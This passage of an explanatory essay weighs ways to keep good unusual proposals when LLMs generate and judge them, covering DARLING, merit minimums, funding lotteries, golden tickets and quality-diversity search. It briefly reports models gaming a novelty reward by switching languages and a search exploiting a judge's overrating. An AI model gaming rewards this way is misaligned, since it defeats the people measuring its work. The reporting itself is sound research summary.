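| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DivPO preserved variety with some loss of judged quality, while DARLING improved both. The variety scores may overstate DARLING's improvement, because its classifier and NoveltyBench's were trained on the same human labels. The quality scores depend on an LLM judge, and no human readers checked them.

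In one example, the larger model was asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet. It originally gave Amazon all four times. After DARLING, it gave Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. These answers are more diverse, but they suggest that the added variety consists of well-known brands rather than novel ideas.

The evidence that variety can include more good answers is better in mathematics, because software checked the results. Compared with training on quality alone, DARLING raised the success rate of a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was correct rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. The larger gains over many attempts are consistent with the models having learned more ways to reach a solution.

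The measure of diversity matters. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead of different meanings, the models often earned the reward on maths problems by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was. These models were less accurate on a single attempt than models trained on quality alone.

Newer methods aim to let users get varied answers when they want them. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model to respond to tokens that each select a different way of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also lets the model select different kinds of answer, and reports that this preserves diversity during training on maths and code.

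Business plans and library programmes have no such checks. In DARLING's chat experiments, a reward model gave the quality scores. If that model has learned raters' typicality bias, it will score the keys plan lower than it deserves, and the diversity bonus will have to offset the low score.

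## How should proposals be selected so that good unusual ones survive?

A director who rejects the Friday-night plan may well be right, because unusual proposals are mostly bad. Suppose 2% of unusual proposals are good, and a judge passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 unusual proposals, 20 are good and 980 are bad, so the judge passes 16 good ones and 196 bad ones. Only about 7.5% of the proposals it passes are good.

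The same judge's approvals are much more reliable for ordinary proposals. If 30% of those would succeed, about 63% of the ones it passes are good. The difference comes from the larger share of bad proposals among the unusual ones, not from bias, since the judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

Whether a 7.5% success rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. Testing the proposals that pass is worthwhile, on average, if one success is worth more than about 13 trials. A library that needs only one success has an even chance of finding it within nine trials and a 90% chance within thirty. But if trying a plan meant selling the building, about twelve out of thirteen sales would be mistakes.

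A second judge with the same error rates would raise the share of good proposals to about 25% if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Together, the two judges would also reject 7 of the 20 good proposals. If the second judge repeated the first judge's errors, the share would stay at 7.5%.

The 2% success rate is also hard to check because nobody runs the projects that reviewers reject, as Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* notes about medical grants.

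### A minimum for merit

One remedy is to score merit and novelty separately, reject everything below a minimum merit score, and choose the most novel of the rest. An unworkable plan is then rejected however novel it is, and a plan gains nothing from being safer than necessary. In the rubric example, the keys plan averaged 2.75 out of 5 on the four ordinary criteria, so it would pass a minimum of 2.5 but fail a minimum of 3. If the judge has counted missing precedent against it under several criteria, even a modest minimum could exclude it.

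The rule lowers expected merit but raises expected novelty. In the selection model, an unbiased judge's top choice has an expected merit of 2.51 and an expected novelty of 0. Choosing the most novel of the three best drafts changes these to about 2.20 for merit and 0.85 for novelty, and choosing the most novel of the ten best changes them to about 1.73 and 1.54.

These figures depend on accurate scores, but LLM judges score novelty poorly, even with a fix such as Think-Probe-Respond. LLM judges are better suited to screening out proposals that fall below the minimum, because rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than they separate good answers from excellent ones. A person could then choose from the shortlist.

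In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), human experts followed a similar sequence, scoring an idea's innovativeness only if the idea was specific and technically sound enough. The study didn't follow the ideas into practice. No one has tested whether setting a minimum for merit and then choosing on novelty produces more successful unusual projects.

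### Reserved places and lotteries

A library that can try five plans could reserve one or two places for unusual plans that meet the minimum. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) similarly reserves money for research that may struggle in ordinary peer review because it is risky. NIH announced 56 such awards, worth about $179 million, beginning in 2025.

Reserved places help only if people use them. According to the Good Science Project, the US National Science Foundation once let staff commit 5% of their funds to exploratory grants without peer review, but staff used only about 0.6%. An evaluation still found that some of those grants produced transformative results.

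Someone also has to decide which proposals count as unusual. If this is left to an LLM judge, the "AI-powered peer-learning hub" might take the place meant for the keys plan. Reserving places for unusual proposals is also untested in LLM pipelines.

A lottery among proposals that meet a minimum standard doesn't require anyone to recognise novelty. It removes bias from the final ranking, but not from the decision about which proposals qualify.

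The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried this in a programme for bold research ideas. In the first lottery round, in 2017, it shortlisted 119 of 594 applications. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 applications entered the draw, according to the foundation. The foundation then drew about as many winners as the jury had chosen.

DORA, which campaigns to reform research assessment, reports in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) that the groups selected by jury and by lottery had very similar publications, patents and later careers. The lottery also funded more early-career researchers and more minority subjects. If the jury had been good at picking the best shortlisted proposals, its choices should have done better. However, the lottery also included the jury's choices, which makes the groups less distinct, and similar output doesn't show that the lottery projects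 were more novel.

Since 2022, the British Academy has used a lottery to award grants of up to £10,000 (Times Higher Education, *British Academy trials awarding research grants by lottery*, 2022). About 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold and enter the draw. Applications have risen from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). The academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to assess the research.

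### One strong supporter

In the averaging example, the keys plan would have won if the director had ranked plans by their highest score. But the highest score is less reliable than the average. If five judges have independent errors that follow the same bell curve, the highest of their scores varies about 1.5 times as much as their average. A proposal with more judges is also more likely to get a 10 by chance, so every proposal needs the same number of judges.

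A milder rule gives a proposal some credit when its reviewers disagree. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) showed biomedical researchers real grant abstracts with randomly assigned review scores and asked which projects they would fund. On a nine-point scale, the researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one extra unit of variance. The keys plan received two 10s and three 4s, which give an average of 6.4 and a variance of 8.64. At the same rate, that variance would add about 0.9 points to the average, enough to put the plan ahead of the gaming evening's 7.

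Researchers valued reviewers' disagreement most when a proposal was close to their own field. But when Carson and colleagues cut the budget in a second experiment, participants tended to drop the projects that reviewers disagreed about. The experiments measured researchers' preferences, so they can't show whether such projects succeed more often.

At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy technology, outside experts score proposals, but a programme director decides which to recommend, and the agency nearly always follows the recommendation. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals and 165 completed projects. Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had scored highly. Among proposals with the same highest score, a low score from another reviewer had no detectable effect on whether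 directors chose them.

Of the completed projects, 55% had average scores too low for funding under a simple ranking. These projects did as well as the others on short-term measures such as publications, patents and follow-on investment. But the directors had also read the reviewers' comments and the applicants' replies, so this result is better evidence for letting informed people use their discretion than for an automatic rule. Goldstein and Kearney's data on outcomes ended in early 2016, too soon to identify most breakthroughs.

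Some funders formalise the champion's role with a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer fund one proposal whatever the others think. According to the Danish Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel independently rate each anonymous application. Each reviewer can cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. Its stated reason is that consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, risky or naive.

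*Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) distinguishes tickets that reviewers use before seeing one another's opinions from those they use afterwards. A reviewer using a ticket early may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway, while colleagues' criticism may discourage a reviewer from using one later. Few projects are funded only because of a ticket, so measuring the effect could take many years. The evidence so far is weaker. Interviewees in Aarhus University's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions* described Villum's grants as allowing more creativity than mainstream funding.

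A pipeline could give each LLM judge a golden ticket too, but this is untested. Five copies of one model would be a poor choice of judges for this, because their disagreements would come mostly from random sampling.

### A judge for each expert

Hirota and colleagues' study suggests a more meaningful source of disagreement. In it, 27 experts gave 3,109 scores across six criteria to 307 machine-written product ideas based on patents. The experts often agreed no better than chance on exact scores. In computer science, for example, agreement on technical validity was −0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed more on innovativeness, where agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.47 depending on the field.

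Averaging such scores may produce a standard that no expert holds. Hirota and colleagues therefore compared a judge that saw examples scored by other experts (pooled) with one that saw only examples scored by the expert it was meant to imitate (personalised). The table shows the share of ideas in each expert's top half that the judge also placed in its top half, when each judge saw nine examples.

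| Criterion | Pooled judge | Personalised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.594 | 0.638 |
| Technical validity | 0.455 | 0.621 |
| Innovativeness | 0.681 | 0.560 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.660 | 0.638 |
| User need | 0.611 | 0.619 |
| Market size | 0.486 | 0.667 |

Personalised judges did much better on technical validity and market size but worse on innovativeness. With GPT-5 mini, though, the two kinds of judge matched experts' innovativeness scores about equally well. Personalisation may help less with innovativeness because experts agree more on what counts as innovative, so other people's examples are useful. All the figures are modest, since choosing half the ideas at random would score about 0.5.

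For the library, this might mean using one pooled judge for novelty and three separate judges for merit, modelled on a youth worker, a librarian and a finance officer. The director would see all three merit scores instead of their average, and could let through a plan that only the youth worker's judge rated highly. This combination is untested, and Hirota and colleagues measured only agreement with experts, not whether the products would sell.

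### The best proposal of each kind

The rules so far pick from a finished pool, whereas quality-diversity search keeps the best proposal of each kind while the generator is still working. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adapted a standard version, MAP-Elites, which divides the possible answers into a grid. For the library, one axis might be cost and the other could run from staff control to teenage control.

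The system picks a random proposal from the grid, and a language model writes a variation on it. A model then rates the variation for quality and assigns it to a cell. The system keeps the variation if the cell is empty or if the variation scores higher than the proposal already there. The keys plan would therefore compete only with other cheap plans that teenagers run, not with the gaming evening.

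In tests on short opinions and stories, human raters gave sets of texts from this method a combined score for quality and diversity of 0.772, compared with 0.650 for a search for quality alone. But repeatedly sampling from one fixed prompt scored 0.767, and its texts had a higher average quality. In a poetry test scored by GPT-4, asking directly for poems of randomly chosen genres and tones did about as well as the best version of this method. Much of the benefit may come from naming the kinds of answer wanted, which takes far less work than the search.

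Bradley and colleagues also found that human and model ratings agreed less at the very top of the model's scale, probably because the search had found wording that the judge overrated. The search also explores only the axes that people choose. For example, a grid of cost and control wouldn't preserve a plan whose original feature was its location.

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) recommends existing items, such as companies that Disney might buy, and gives a written reason for each. Instead of a fixed grid, it uses an LLM judge to compare each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If the judge considers the recommendation novel, it enters the archive without competing. Otherwise, it must beat its nearest neighbour in a comparison where the judge isn't told which of the two is new.

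After 1,000 evaluations for Disney, the full system had kept 214 recommendations with an average quality of 2.91 out of 10. A simpler version, which chose companies at random and wrote reasons without earlier examples, had kept 85 with an average of 2.40. Both versions used the same admission rule, so the comparison doesn't test it. When readers' own ratings of books replaced the LLM judge's quality scores, the two versions had similar average quality.

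The low scores for Disney reflect a weakness of the rule, which admits any novel recommendation, however poor. Requiring a minimum level of merit could fix this, but Ishida and colleagues don't do so. A lucky score can also keep a weak proposal in place. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reduces this risk by scoring each entry three times, using the median, and regularly rechecking a tenth of the best entries.

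### When to pay for experts or a trial

LLM judges are cheap enough to read every proposal. A run of *QD-Rec* with 1,000 evaluations cost between $13 and $62, including the writing, or at most about six cents per evaluation. Human review costs far more, about $1,700 in faculty time per US health-research application by one older estimate. At that price, expert review would cost $1.7 million for the 1,000 unusual proposals in the opening example, but about $360,000 for the 212 that the judge passed.

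That saving is worthwhile only if the judge rejects few good proposals, so experts should audit the judge first. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which needed thousands of comparisons between research ideas, checked its LLM judges against experts before using them on larger samples.

Experts should replace the model judge when an action is costly or irreversible, or when model judges disagree about a possible danger. The experts should look for specific flaws instead of giving one overall mark, since scientists in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment also marked down the most novel proposals. No study has yet compared the two approaches on unusual machine-written plans.

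A trial is better when failure is cheap and experts can't predict the result. The cost of research trials varies widely. Thirty trials at the British Academy's limit of £10,000 would cost £300,000. The Villum Foundation offers up to 2 million Danish kroner for as long as two years, so thirty of its largest grants would cost 60 million kroner.

The library can start much smaller, by giving teenagers the keys for one Friday with a librarian in the next room. That wouldn't show how they behave when no adult is there, but it would cost only an evening's wages and snacks.
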